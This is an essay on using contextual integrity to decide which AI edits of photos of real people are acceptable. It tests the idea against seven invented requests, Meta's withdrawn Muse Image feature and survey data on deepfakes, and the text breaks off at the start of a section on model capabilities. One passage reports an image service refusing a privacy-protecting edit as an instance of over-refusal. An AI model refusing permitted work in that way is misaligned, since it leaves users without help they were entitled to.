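# Contextual integrity as a basis for deciding when AI may edit photos of real people

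## What the model has to decide, and seven requests to test any rule

In AI photo editing, a user uploads a photograph and types an instruction such as "make it winter", and a generative model returns an altered version within seconds. The photograph often shows a real person, who may not be the user. The companies that run these models therefore need a rule for which edits of real people to carry out. They could base it on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is intact when information flows according to the norms of the social setting it came from.

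People faked photographs long before computers. Bariach, Hogan and McBride trace the AI version to a Reddit user called "deepfake", who swapped celebrities' faces into pornographic videos (*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, 2024). "Deepfake" now means any realistic generated or altered image, video or recording of a real person. The early tools did little besides swap faces, and anything more ambitious took technical skill. That barrier had largely gone by March 2025, when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* described a model that could take images as inputs and transform them. That August, Sharon and Brichtova invited users of Google's Gemini app to supply a photo and say what they wanted changed (*Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, 2025).

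Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM ...*, report that users of Google's image models, known as Nano Banana, made more than 200 million images in the first week and more than 50 billion by May 2026. The researchers, all at Google, sorted 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 into clusters without looking at any images or prompts. In the clusters that matched social-media trends, nearly 80% of conversations mentioned a person or asked for one. That figure excludes all other uses and counts imaginary people as well as real ones, so the share of all edits that involve a real face is unknown. But some clusters almost certainly involve real faces, judging by titles such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores" and "Personalized Sports Jersey Edits for Photos".

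### From a photo and a sentence to a new picture

Older editing software changes individual pixels under the user's direct control. A retoucher who wants to remove a lamp post paints over it, and everything outside the brushstrokes stays unchanged. Generative editing works differently. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear account of one such model, built by Black Forest Labs.

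A compression network first turns the uploaded photo into a sequence of tokens, which are short lists of numbers that summarise the image. The model also creates a second sequence, filled with random noise, which will become the new picture. A position code distinguishes the two sequences. The main network takes in the noise, the photo's tokens and the instruction, and predicts how to shift the noise a little closer to a finished image. It repeats this until the noise is gone, and a decoder converts the result into pixels.

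The network learns to do this from millions of examples, each with a finished picture *x*, a source photo *y* and an instruction *c*. Training blends the finished picture with noise *ε* in varying proportions, *z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*, where *t* runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). From the blend, the photo and the instruction, the network learns to predict the difference *ε* − *x*. A network that predicts this well can start from pure noise at *t* = 1 and work back to a clean picture at *t* = 0. In effect, it has learned the distribution *p*(*x* | *y*, *c*), which describes how likely each picture is given the photo and the instruction. When *y* is empty, the same network makes a picture from text alone.

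The model redraws the face from noise, using the photo as a guide, rather than copying it. The person therefore stays recognisable only as far as the model has been trained to preserve their likeness. Developers train models for this directly. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Alibaba's image model with one reward for following the instruction and another for preserving identity and structure in the regions that the instruction leaves alone.

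*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) used face-recognition software to measure how well image models preserve a person's face, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. For OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits. It was also lower for small faces, at about 0.56 for those shorter than a tenth of the image's height and about 0.71 for larger ones. Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells an add-on that wins their benchmark, so they have a reason to make the unaided models look bad. However, Batifol and colleagues had already called drift over repeated edits an open problem. OpenAI's successor model seems better. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that it preserved likeness much more faithfully, although the trials the article describes involved a cat, a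 tattoo and a logo.

Likeness here means a depiction from which a viewer can recognise a particular real person. Bariach and colleagues reach a similar definition after reading a century and a half of court cases, where they found no objective test of resemblance, only the judgement of viewers. The Phota Labs study encountered the same lack of an objective test in its technical work. It accepted human ratings only from the subjects and people who knew them, because a stranger can miss the small errors that make a portrait wrong.

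The uploaded photo also matters because it supplies the person's likeness. A model that works from text alone can depict only people it already knows from training, which in practice mostly means famous people. Bariach and colleagues call this prior knowledge "indexical sufficiency" and point out that an editing model doesn't need it. A list of protected celebrity names therefore helps somewhat against text prompts, but it doesn't protect a schoolteacher whose picture somebody has saved from the web. In 2024 Bariach and colleagues also described photo-based systems as inflexible and said they mostly altered the area around the person. That limit no longer holds, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent across pictures.

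### Four parties, one of them missing

Every edit to a photo of a real person involves a requester, who supplies the photo and the instruction; a depicted person, who appears in the photo; viewers, who see the result; and a provider, the company that runs the model and sets its policy. Most of the difficulty disappears when the requester is also the depicted person, as in a selfie, so the hard requests are those where they are different people.

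The provider has to decide on limited evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes one company's checks. A language model reviews the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which can read both images and text, then examines the uploaded photo, both alone and together with the instruction, and checks the output before the user sees it. These checks are thorough, but the photo, instruction and output may not show whether the woman in the photo is the requester's sister, client or former girlfriend, or whether she knows about the request. The requester can volunteer this information but can also make it up.

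The provider must answer a request before knowing who will see the image, which may end up in a family chat or on a public account. This is a problem because most of the harms that Bariach and colleagues catalogue arise when an image circulates, since the person who made it knows that it is fake. Sexual depictions are among the exceptions, because making one can already violate the person shown.

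The person in the photo has no part in the exchange and few ways to defend themselves. Researchers have tried to "immunise" photos by adding invisible changes that make editing models fail. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on such defences, changes tuned against one model and one instruction do not reliably work against others, which leaves people who share photos almost entirely unprotected against the most widely used commercial systems.

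Refusal is still not a safe default, because over-refusal also harms people, though less visibly. Over-refusal means declining a request that the policy, properly applied, would allow. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, reports a possible case. In September 2026, a GPT-based image service rejected a request to make the singer Taylor Swift unidentifiable in a photo, an edit meant to protect privacy. We cannot tell from one rejection how often this happens. A provider's refusal also cannot stop someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, because, as Wu and colleagues observe, a hosted service's moderation does not apply there.

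Three tests compete to guide the decision:

- The contextual integrity test asks whether the edit, and the use of the result, fit the norms of the setting the photo came from.
- The consent test asks whether the depicted person has agreed to the edit.
- The harm test asks whether the damage the edit is likely to do outweighs its benefit.

### The seven requests

The seven requests below are invented. The last column lists facts that the provider usually won't have unless the requester mentions them. These facts matter because each request raises two questions: whether the edit is acceptable given all the facts, and what a model should do given only the photo and the sentence. A rule might answer the first question correctly and still be useless for the second.

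| Request | Photo | Instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A couple at their wedding, with a man behind them | "Remove the man in the background." | The man is a stranger to the couple, who are making the request. |
| B | An employee's headshot | "Tidy this up for our website." | The requester is the employee's manager. |
| C | A clothed woman at a party | "Put her in swimwear." | She is an acquaintance of the requester, who took the photo from her public social-media page. |
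| D | A serving head of government at a lectern | "Put him in a clown costume." | The requester has not said where the picture will go. |
| E | A creased, faded portrait of an old woman | "Restore this photo of my grandmother and animate it so that she smiles." | She is dead, and has other living relatives. |
| F | A man in his front garden | "Turn this into a police mugshot of my neighbour Alan Pettifer, with his name on the board." | The police have never arrested him. |
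| G | A famous actor at a premiere, and a scented candle | "Show her holding our candle." | The requester runs the shop that sells the candle. |

Request A is a very ordinary photo edit. *REALEDIT* (Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 57,000 edits that Reddit users asked other people to make, from images posted between 2012 and 2021, and removing strangers from the background was a typical request. The request is awkward for a rule because the man never agreed to any use of his image, and the couple have no way to find him and ask. The edit also removes his likeness from a picture, whereas most worries about deepfakes concern adding one. The same wording could be used to erase a witness from a photo of an accident.

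The manager in B may be doing the employee a favour, or may be changing a face the employee was happy with. An employee who supplied a headshot for the website has agreed to some use of it, but perhaps not to this edit, and may find it hard to object to the boss. "Tidy" is also vague. The manager might mean only stray hairs and a grey background, but Bariach and colleagues warn that image models can pull a person's features towards whatever dominates their training data, including stereotypically white ideals of attractiveness. A vague instruction may therefore change more than the manager intended.

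Request C is hard to judge because the same four words can produce a swimwear catalogue photo or an image that humiliates the person in it. Swimwear is normal clothing, the photo was public, and shops routinely make edits like this. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that changes of clothing were among the most common features of e-commerce conversations, and one of their clusters consists of putting apparel on models and mannequins. But the request is also close to non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person, produced or shared without that person's consent. Canada's privacy commissioner found in 2026 that people had been making such images with Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI.

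Mockery of people in power is an old form of political speech, but the clown costume in D may not be enough to show viewers that the picture is a joke. Wu and colleagues list a fabricated photograph of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket among the images that fact-checkers have had to deal with, so odd clothing doesn't guarantee that viewers will recognize a realistic picture as fake. The model also has to know who the man is. The leader of a small country looks much like any other man in a suit, and a rule that gives more latitude for politicians than for private citizens depends on telling them apart.

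Request E asks for both restoration and animation, which differ more than they seem to. Restoration tries to recover what the camera recorded, but when the damage is severe the model has to guess, and Ren and colleagues found that the restored face then differs more from the true one. Animation gives the grandmother a smile she may never have had. People want such edits for tender reasons. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people editing their own photos with AI, one participant asked the model to make a boy smile, and the title suggests how such edits can feel. But nobody can ask the grandmother, and she has other descendants besides the grandchild making the request.

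The picture in F shows a man, a height chart and a name. None of it is indecent or violent, so a filter for forbidden content would find nothing to block. Any harm would come from the implication that the man was arrested. Bariach and colleagues separate what an image plainly shows from what it suggests to viewers who know the context, and their example of the latter is a fake photo of Donald Trump under arrest. Newspapers could check whether Trump had been arrested, but none will check for Alan Pettifer. The mugshot might be a prop for his birthday party, with his friends in on it, or it might go to his employer, and the legible name on the board makes the second use more effective.

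The picture in request G flatters the actor and makes the candle look expensive. The only false belief viewers might take from it is that she endorses the shop. Even that may be true, because she may have signed a contract that lets the shop produce this image, and the provider has no way of knowing. Product pictures with people in them are routine, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that people were the most common feature in e-commerce conversations. If the shop had hired an unknown model for the same pose, only the face in the picture would differ.

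## Describing an edit as a flow of information: contextual integrity

Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to explain what can be wrong with watching people in public, as when shops tracked customers through loyalty cards and cameras filmed the streets. The usual accounts of privacy gave little reason to object, since the people being watched were in plain view. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that such monitoring still violates a right to privacy, because people reveal information under the norms of a particular setting and the monitoring breaks those norms. The requester in C, who took a woman's photo from her public page, could offer the same excuse as the owner of a street camera, that anyone could see it.

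### What the theory holds

Contextual integrity builds on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divided society into "spheres of justice", each with its own rules for sharing things out. Nissenbaum calls her version of these spheres contexts. *Privacy in Context* (2010), her book-length account of the theory, describes a context as a structured social setting with its own activities, roles, norms and purposes. In health care, for example, the roles include doctor and patient, the activities include examinations, and one of the purposes is to cure disease. A context is different from a place. Two surgeons who discuss a friend's divorce in a hospital corridor are talking as friends, so the norms of friendship apply.

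Some of a context's norms govern information about people. The 2004 article distinguished two kinds. Norms of appropriateness settle what people may reveal in a given setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary. Norms of distribution settle where the information may go next. By 2010 Nissenbaum was using a single form of norm with five parts, or parameters:

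- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it is about;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a face;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. *Privacy in Context* gives confidentiality, reciprocity, need, entitlement, compulsion and sale as examples. Consent is another, and it ranks no higher than the rest. When police collect evidence under a judge's warrant, the flow can be proper without the suspect's consent.

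Under contextual integrity, a patient who tells a doctor everything loses no privacy, because the information flows as the norms of health care require. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, contrasts ten people who each glimpse a shopper's trolley on ten different days with one company that records the contents every time. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient differs. Cameras also change the transmission principle. People can see a passer-by who looks at them, but not who is watching through a camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal.

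The book sets out nine steps for judging a new practice. The evaluator first describes the practice as a flow of information, naming the context and filling in the parameters, then compares it with the entrenched norms, the expectations people in that context already hold. If the practice departs from them, it counts as a prima facie violation, meaning it is presumed wrong unless someone can show otherwise. The evaluator then asks whether the practice deserves to replace the old one. The 2019 article divides this question into three layers: who gains and who loses, what happens to moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the context.

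This focus on purposes distinguishes the theory from a cost-benefit analysis. For instance, doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, even though this breaks strict confidentiality and the patient may object. Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of health care. The same reasoning counts against passing medical records to employers, because patients who feared disclosure might lie to their doctors or avoid care.

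### One edit, two flows

None of these texts deals with edited photographs, but splitting an edit into two flows helps in applying the theory. In the upload, the requester sends an existing photo to the provider, on that company's terms. In the release, the requester passes the altered likeness to viewers, who may be a family or the whole internet. The depicted person is the subject of both flows, but nearly everything else can differ. The norms for judging both come largely from the setting in which the requester obtained the photo, because that setting shaped what the depicted person could expect to happen to it.

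In Request B, for example, a manager asks the model to tidy an employee's headshot. The table lists the parameters for the upload, a release on the firm's website, and a release to a private group chat.

| Parameter | Upload | Release on the website | Release to the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The manager | The manager | The manager |
| Recipient | The provider | The firm's customers | The manager's friends |
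| Subject | The employee | The employee | The employee |
| Information type | The original headshot | The tidied headshot | The tidied headshot |
| Transmission principle | The provider's terms of use | The employee supplied the photo at the firm's request | The employee supplied the photo at the firm's request |

A headshot on the company website stays within the workplace context. Firms commonly ask staff for a portrait and show it to customers, who like to know who they are dealing with. Light retouching fits that practice because portrait photographers did it long before AI. If the manager only removes stray hairs and greys the background, publishing the photo follows workplace norms. Uploading it to the AI provider also raises little concern, because firms often send photos to outside designers. It would raise more if the provider kept the headshot to train its models, a purpose the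 employee had no reason to expect.

Suppose that the manager posts the identical picture in the chat. Only the recipient has changed, but no workplace norm entitles managers to share staff portraits with their friends. The release is therefore a prima facie violation and is acceptable only if the evaluation justifies it. The friends may get some amusement, while the employee risks ridicule. The manager is also unfairly using authority over staff for a private end. Employees who expect such treatment will be slower to hand over a photo next time, which damages the legitimate use of portraits at work. No significant benefit offsets these harms, so the verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable.

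Sharing the portrait in the chat is unacceptable because the people there receive it as the manager's friends. The problem is not a loss of secrecy, since the website shows the employee to far more people than the chat does, and the manager's friends could have looked there. If the chat belonged to the employee's own team, and the manager posted the portrait to welcome a new colleague, sharing it would be acceptable.

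Other parameters can change the verdict too. If the model responds to "tidy" by slimming the employee's face and lightening their skin, the recipients are still customers, but the information type has changed from a portrait to a picture that no longer shows the employee accurately. If the employee had supplied the photo only for a security pass, publishing it on the website would breach the transmission principle.

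All this is awkward for the provider, because the upload looks the same in every version and the verdict depends mostly on the release.

### Three days of Muse Image

On 7 July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an image model called Muse Image with a feature that drew on Instagram photos. The feature provides a real case on which to test the theory. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), anyone who knew a person's Instagram username could generate images of that person's face if the account was public. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the feature covered any adult's public account and that Meta did not notify the people depicted. The system was opt-out, so Meta allowed the use of a person's likeness until they objected.

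Users immediately objected that their public posts should not become reference material for AI without meaningful consent, according to Android Authority's *Meta just killed Instagram's controversial AI feature after user backlash* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a large Hollywood talent agency, called the rollout irresponsible, according to Proton (2026), a company that sells privacy software. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA described the default setting as "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, conceding that it had "missed the mark", as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

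Four of the five parameters had changed, and only the subject stayed the same. Before July, people who posted publicly could expect strangers to look at their photos, comment on them and perhaps pass them on. Account holders chose which photos to send out, and viewers saw those photos. With Muse Image, Meta supplied the photos to its model whenever another user asked, and viewers could receive scenes for which the person had never posed. The transmission principle changed from the account holder's decision to post a picture to a stranger's decision to request one, without notice to the account holder. The new flow also fares badly when evaluated. Requesters gained some entertainment and Meta gained an attraction for its chatbot, while account holders bore the risk. Many of them might have made their accounts private or posted less, which would have undermined the sharing that Instagram exists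 for.

A simpler explanation is that Meta let people use others' faces without their permission. Most of the critics described it that way, and Axios presented the dispute as a choice between asking people first and making them opt out.

Contextual integrity distinguishes Meta's Muse image rollout from earlier photo editing, which missing consent cannot do because it applies to both. Before 7 July, anyone could already save a stranger's public photo and upload it to another company's editor without that person's consent. The law firm CMS noted in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that the underlying technology was not particularly novel. The change was that the company holding the photos began to supply them as raw material for editing, although people had given them to Instagram for display. In the theory's terms, both the sender and the transmission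 principle had changed.

The theory also helps establish what a public post permits. Meta could have argued that people who chose a public account had agreed to let others use their photos. PPC Land, a marketing news site, observed that these people have not necessarily consented to having their photos used in someone else's generated image. That seems right, but explaining why a public setting permits viewing a photo and not generating images from it requires appealing to a norm, which is what people ordinarily understand by posting in public.

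Still, one episode is weak evidence. Meta is more prominent than most companies that offer editing tools, typing a username is easier than saving a photo, and the Hollywood organisations had a commercial interest in performers' faces. Any of these could account for much of the uproar. Both explanations also predict that people would have been less angry if Meta had asked first. Consent is itself a transmission principle, so contextual integrity can explain almost any complaint about consent, which makes it hard to refute with a case like this.

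The theory has a clearer advantage in suggesting remedies. Nissenbaum points out that regulators and designers can adjust any of the five parameters. Meta could have restricted the feature to people who follow each other, told account holders about every picture, or let them approve each one before anybody else saw it.

### Does an edit transfer information or invent it?

Contextual integrity concerns information that passes from one party to another, but an edit may convey nothing true. Request F, the mugshot, is a clear example because the police have never arrested Alan Pettifer, so there is no arrest record to leak. One might conclude that F is a problem of defamation, to which a theory of privacy doesn't apply.

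Nissenbaum's 2019 article offers part of a reply, although its subject is data analysis. The American retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that the inferred information is of a new type, and that an evaluator must judge its flow separately, however the company arrived at it. She rejects the assumption, made by defenders of such practices, that a company which holds purchase data legitimately may treat its inferences under the same rules. She compares the case to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by saying its ingredients are harmless. By the same reasoning, an evaluator must judge the mugshot separately, even if the photo of the man in his garden was innocent.

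The analogy is imperfect because Target was trying to discover something true, which is not the image model's purpose. But Nissenbaum also applies her argument to categories that marketers invented, such as "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people with low net worth in the countryside. These labels matter because companies treat people differently based on them, just as an employer who believed the mugshot would treat Pettifer differently.

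Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) address fabrication more directly in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*. They suggest that disinformation may violate contextual integrity because it defies a norm of truthfulness, which applies to many but not all acts of communication. This would explain why the same invented picture can be harmless in one context and wrong in another. An employer who receives a mugshot expects it to be genuine, whereas guests at Pettifer's birthday party know it is a prop. The clown costume in D is acceptable on similar grounds, provided that viewers can tell it is satire. Canada's privacy commissioner has found that a false image is still personal information, which gives some official support to treating an invention as information about a person.

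In Request A, the stranger at the wedding appears in the upload but not in the release, so viewers learn less about him than they would from the original. Truthfulness is an issue only if his absence misleads viewers.

A drawback of extending the theory's norms to include truthfulness is that it then covers much besides privacy. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, quotes the legal scholar Lisa Austin's worry that harassment, defamation and negligent misstatement are more precise names for many misuses of information, and that a focus on contextual norms in general may blur the distinctions between them. A provider needs these distinctions less than a court does, because it only has to decide whether to make the picture. But if the main reason to refuse F is a damaging falsehood, the harm test reaches the same decision more simply.

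Edits that only the requester sees are harder to describe as flows of information. Suppose the requester in C makes the swimwear picture and shows it to no one. The picture shows the model's estimate of the woman's body. An evaluator could count the requester as a recipient who has obtained a kind of picture the woman never shared. That reading is strained, since the wrong seems to lie in what the requester did with her photo and not in where any information went.

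Adding a sixth parameter to the theory, for how information is used, would help. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to do this, and in 2019 she wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was concerned that a company can get around limits on data sharing by buying the firm that holds the data. For photo editing, the extra parameter would allow a norm under which acquaintances may look at a party photo of the woman but may not use it to make an image of her half-dressed, regardless of who sees the result.

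### When the norms are missing, disputed or unjust

Prégent (2025) objects in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* that when a new practice has no established norms to compare it with, people borrow norms from a similar context, and can choose that context to suit themselves. Nissenbaum compared web search to a library, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should treat queries the same way. Prégent points out that newspapers and the Yellow Pages are also public stores of information, and that their norms favour openness. Even an evaluator who settles on the library has to choose between norms, because the USA Patriot Act gave the government access to records that the librarians' own code protected.

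People can make the same move with photo edits. Animating the grandmother in E could count as an extension of photo restoration, which few people mind, or as something closer to hiring an actor to impersonate her. The requester in C might compare the edit to a fashion catalogue, while the woman might compare it to a peephole. Social media make the choice harder because, as van de Poel (2022) argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, they blur the boundaries between friendship, work and public debate, leaving people unsure which norms to apply.

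Diamantis expects this uncertainty to favour companies if courts ever adopt the theory. Companies can afford to argue for their own description of a context, and if they lose, they can return with a modified product. Any practice that lasts long enough may become part of what people expect, and later practices are then compared against it. If Meta had kept its Instagram feature running for five years, it might have been able to cite users' settled expectations.

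Nissenbaum replies that an evaluator does not need a precedent and can map the flow, then go straight to interests, values and the purposes of the context. She adds that where norms are missing, contextual integrity does no worse than other theories in which social norms play a role. Skipping the precedent answers one of Prégent's complaints, that a practice which matches a badly chosen precedent is never morally evaluated. But it also gives up much of what made the theory distinctive, because an evaluator without norms weighs interests and values much as under the harm test, with the purposes of the context as the main addition. Prégent, following the critic James Rule, doubts that people will agree on those purposes either. American health care exists to relieve suffering, but somebody could argue that its dominant values are those of an efficient market.

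The objection is much stronger against some requests than others. Prégent does not object to using the theory when a new tool enters a settled context, such as a virtual assistant in a medical practice. Requests A and B fit this case because people retouched wedding photos and staff portraits long before they had generative models. Low-cost animation of the dead is a better candidate for what Prégent calls a socially disruptive technology, one that unsettles the norms themselves. Prégent thinks we can use contextual integrity to judge such technologies only in retrospect. Surveys may show more agreement than the critics expect, but they cannot settle whether the majority is right.

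Some clear norms do not deserve protection. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum concedes that the comparison with existing norms is "inherently conservative", because it treats every departure as suspect. She defends a presumption in favour of established norms because they tend to reflect a settled compromise between many interests. A new practice can overcome the presumption if it proves morally better. Van de Poel answers that norms also survive because they suit the powerful, and that a technology can reinforce an injustice without breaking any norm.

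Request B could easily go wrong in this way. A firm may have always retouched its staff portraits towards one idea of a professional face, with lighter skin and straighter hair. An image model that does the same in seconds follows the firm's existing practice, so the comparison reveals no problem. An evaluator who then considered fairness would object, and Nissenbaum hopes that such an analysis will expose "the tyranny of convention". But to catch these cases, someone would have to do the moral evaluation even when the comparison reveals nothing, and no provider can do that separately for billions of edits.

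Conservatism is still useful here. Van de Poel was responding to the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill, who argues for caution about discarding a norm before anyone understands its purpose. In photo editing, that caution mostly protects the depicted person, who did not ask for the new tool.

### Using the theory in name only

A provider could also use the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models and judged that eight departed from Nissenbaum's idea of privacy as appropriate flow. Some measured leaks of sensitive data, others tried to minimise what a model shares, and others checked compliance with laws and regulations. They often used "context" to mean the task at hand rather than a social sphere with its own roles and purposes. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu stress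 that legality is not the test, since photographing a stranger on a train may be lawful and still violate that person's privacy. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, repeat the criticism and call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for tools that protect what users type into chatbots.

Both papers are about language models, but makers of image editors could take the same shortcuts. A filter that blocks only nudity considers just the information type, and it would let the mugshot through. A checkbox for requesters to confirm they have permission covers only the transmission principle, which reduces the theory to consent. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu hold that an analysis missing any of the five parameters is inconclusive. By that standard, the analysis of most requests to a general-purpose editor would be inconclusive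 because the recipient isn't specified.

Nissenbaum is more lenient and lets designers set some parameters in advance where the setting makes this safe, as in health care, where the subject is usually the patient. A product built only for staff portraits could likewise assume that the sender is an employer, the subject an employee and the recipients customers, so its makers could concentrate on how much retouching is acceptable. Ganesh and colleagues similarly recommend separate deployments for uses with very different privacy needs. General-purpose editors such as ChatGPT and Gemini accept wedding photos, staff portraits and pranks through the same text box, so the model would have to work out which norms apply.

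## Finding the norms, and whether a model can recognise them

A model can apply contextual norms only if somebody has worked out what they are. Doctors have written rules of confidentiality, but no written rule covers when an acquaintance may edit a photo of a woman to show her in swimwear. Researchers can estimate unwritten norms with a vignette survey, in which participants read short scenarios that differ in a few details and rate how acceptable each one is. Because the researchers assign the details at random, they can attribute a difference in ratings to the detail that changed, such as whether the recipient is an insurer or a hospital.

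*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) based its survey closely on contextual integrity. Participants rated stories about organisations collecting people's ChatGPT conversations. Each story combined one option from each of seven lists, which included the recipient, the purpose, the topic of the conversations and whether the users had consented. The lists allow 10,080 different stories, so each participant rated a random 30.

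*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises the results from 300 American ChatGPT users. How acceptable they found a story depended especially on the recipient and the purpose. Consent made a story more acceptable, but didn't fully compensate for a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose. This is some evidence against a rule based on consent alone, although people may feel differently about their faces than about their chat histories.

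### How people judge fake videos of themselves

The closest survey to photo editing is by Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*. They asked 315 Americans to imagine that somebody had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The stories varied three details:

- the creator was an intimate partner or a stranger;
- the video showed the participant playing a sport, saying something or performing a sexual act;
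- the purpose was entertainment, sexual pleasure or harm to the participant.

These details combine into 18 stories, and each participant saw three. Participants rated making the video, three ways of sharing it, and seeking it out.

In the median story, about 90% of participants called making the video unacceptable, and about 94% objected to sharing it. But opinions varied widely with the details. Only 32% objected when a partner made a sports video for entertainment, and 45% objected when a partner made a video of them saying something for entertainment. At least 82% objected to each story that involved a sexual act.

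The table shows how much each detail affected the ratings, with the other details held constant. Each figure is an odds ratio, the factor by which a change in that detail multiplies the odds of a more favourable rating. If 10% of people accept something, a change with an odds ratio of 3.2 raises that to about 26%.

| Change in the story | Making the video | Sharing it privately |
|---|---|---|
| Partner instead of stranger | 3.2 | 1.7 |
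| Sport instead of sexual act | 13.4 | 34.7 |
| Saying something instead of sexual act | 5.4 | 11.0 |
| Entertainment instead of harm | 18.9 | 11.5 |
| Sexual pleasure instead of harm | 7.4 | 1.4 (could be chance) |

The effect of each detail also depended on the others, as contextual integrity predicts. Participants trusted partners more than strangers, but not when the partner meant to harm them. When the purpose was harm, the odds of a better rating were about 49 times as high for a sports video as for a sexual one. When the purpose was sexual pleasure, they were only about 4 times as high. One participant found the idea of a stranger enjoying such a video creepy, "even if it's just sports". A filter that checks only a picture's content would miss how the creator and purpose change people's judgments.

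Purpose had one of the largest effects, yet it isn't among the theory's five parameters. That supports the proposal to add a sixth, for how information is used. It is also a problem for providers, who rarely know the purpose.

Lack of consent was the most common reason that participants gave for objecting, but the survey could not measure how much permission would have reduced objections, because every story said they were unaware of the video. Brigham and colleagues do offer a rough comparison. Of 154 people who read about a partner making a sexual video of them, 116 found it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images together, and none found the secret AI video totally acceptable. Consent probably explains much of that gap, but the two cases also differ in whether the images are real.

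An average can hide disagreement between groups, which leaves open whose norm should count. Among men, the odds of a better rating were about 6 times as high when the creator was a partner rather than a stranger. Among everyone else, nearly all of them women, the odds were less than twice as high. A provider that based its rule for partners on the average would be more permissive than many women want, and Brigham and colleagues note that women are the main victims of image-based sexual abuse.

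The survey gives only partial guidance on the seven requests. It supports caution about C, the swimwear edit, because the requester is an acquaintance and the result may be sexual. It also supports judging F, the mugshot, by whether the requester wants to amuse people or hurt Alan Pettifer. But none of the survey's stories involved a manager, a grandchild or a shop, and a video of someone playing a sport is a poor stand-in for a tidied headshot.

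### Ordinary edits and other countries

There is less evidence on everyday edits. Brigham and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people worried less about non-sexual deepfakes made for humour or entertainment, or with consent and a traceable origin. They also describe a study by Kugler and Pace in which labelling a video as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual deepfakes but not in sexual ones. A label might therefore make D, the politician in a clown costume, more acceptable but have little effect on C.

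General opinion polls can't fill the gap. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey conducted that summer, found that 90% of respondents were concerned about deepfakes and 8% had made one. But someone worried about deepfakes could still want a stranger removed from a wedding photo. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, a study of people editing their own pictures, participants in Sydney brought three meaningful photos, from roughly one, five and ten years earlier, and edited them with a FLUX.1 Kontext model. Such studies can show why a grandchild might want the portrait in E to smile, but not whether the other relatives would mind.

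A survey on photo editing could use the same method with different lists. Its stories might vary who asks for the edit, where the photo came from, what changes, who sees the result and whether the person depicted agreed. Varying consent along with the other factors would directly test whether context still matters once people have given permission, which is the main point on which contextual integrity and the consent test disagree.

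Norms also differ between places. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45. In the American survey, an entertaining purpose made a video much more acceptable, but the Bangladeshi women rarely saw deepfakes as entertainment. Many thought that a woman would be blamed for a sexual fake even if people knew it was false. One woman and her boyfriend had used an app to make playful kissing and hugging videos. After they broke up and she married, he sent the videos to her husband. She had taken part in making them, so the wrong lay in whom he sent them to and why.

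Fifteen interviews can't establish what most Bangladeshis think, and the researchers did not ask Americans the same questions. Still, a picture seen as a harmless joke in one country could ruin a woman's reputation in another. A provider with users around the world would need norms for many societies, and would have to decide which society's norms apply when the person requesting the edit and the person in the photo live in different ones.

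### What models know and what they do

Even if a provider had a reliable list of norms, the model would still have to recognise which ones apply to a request and then act on them. The tests below give only indirect evidence of whether models can do this, because they mostly measure whether models disclose private information and don't measure whether models edit photos appropriately.

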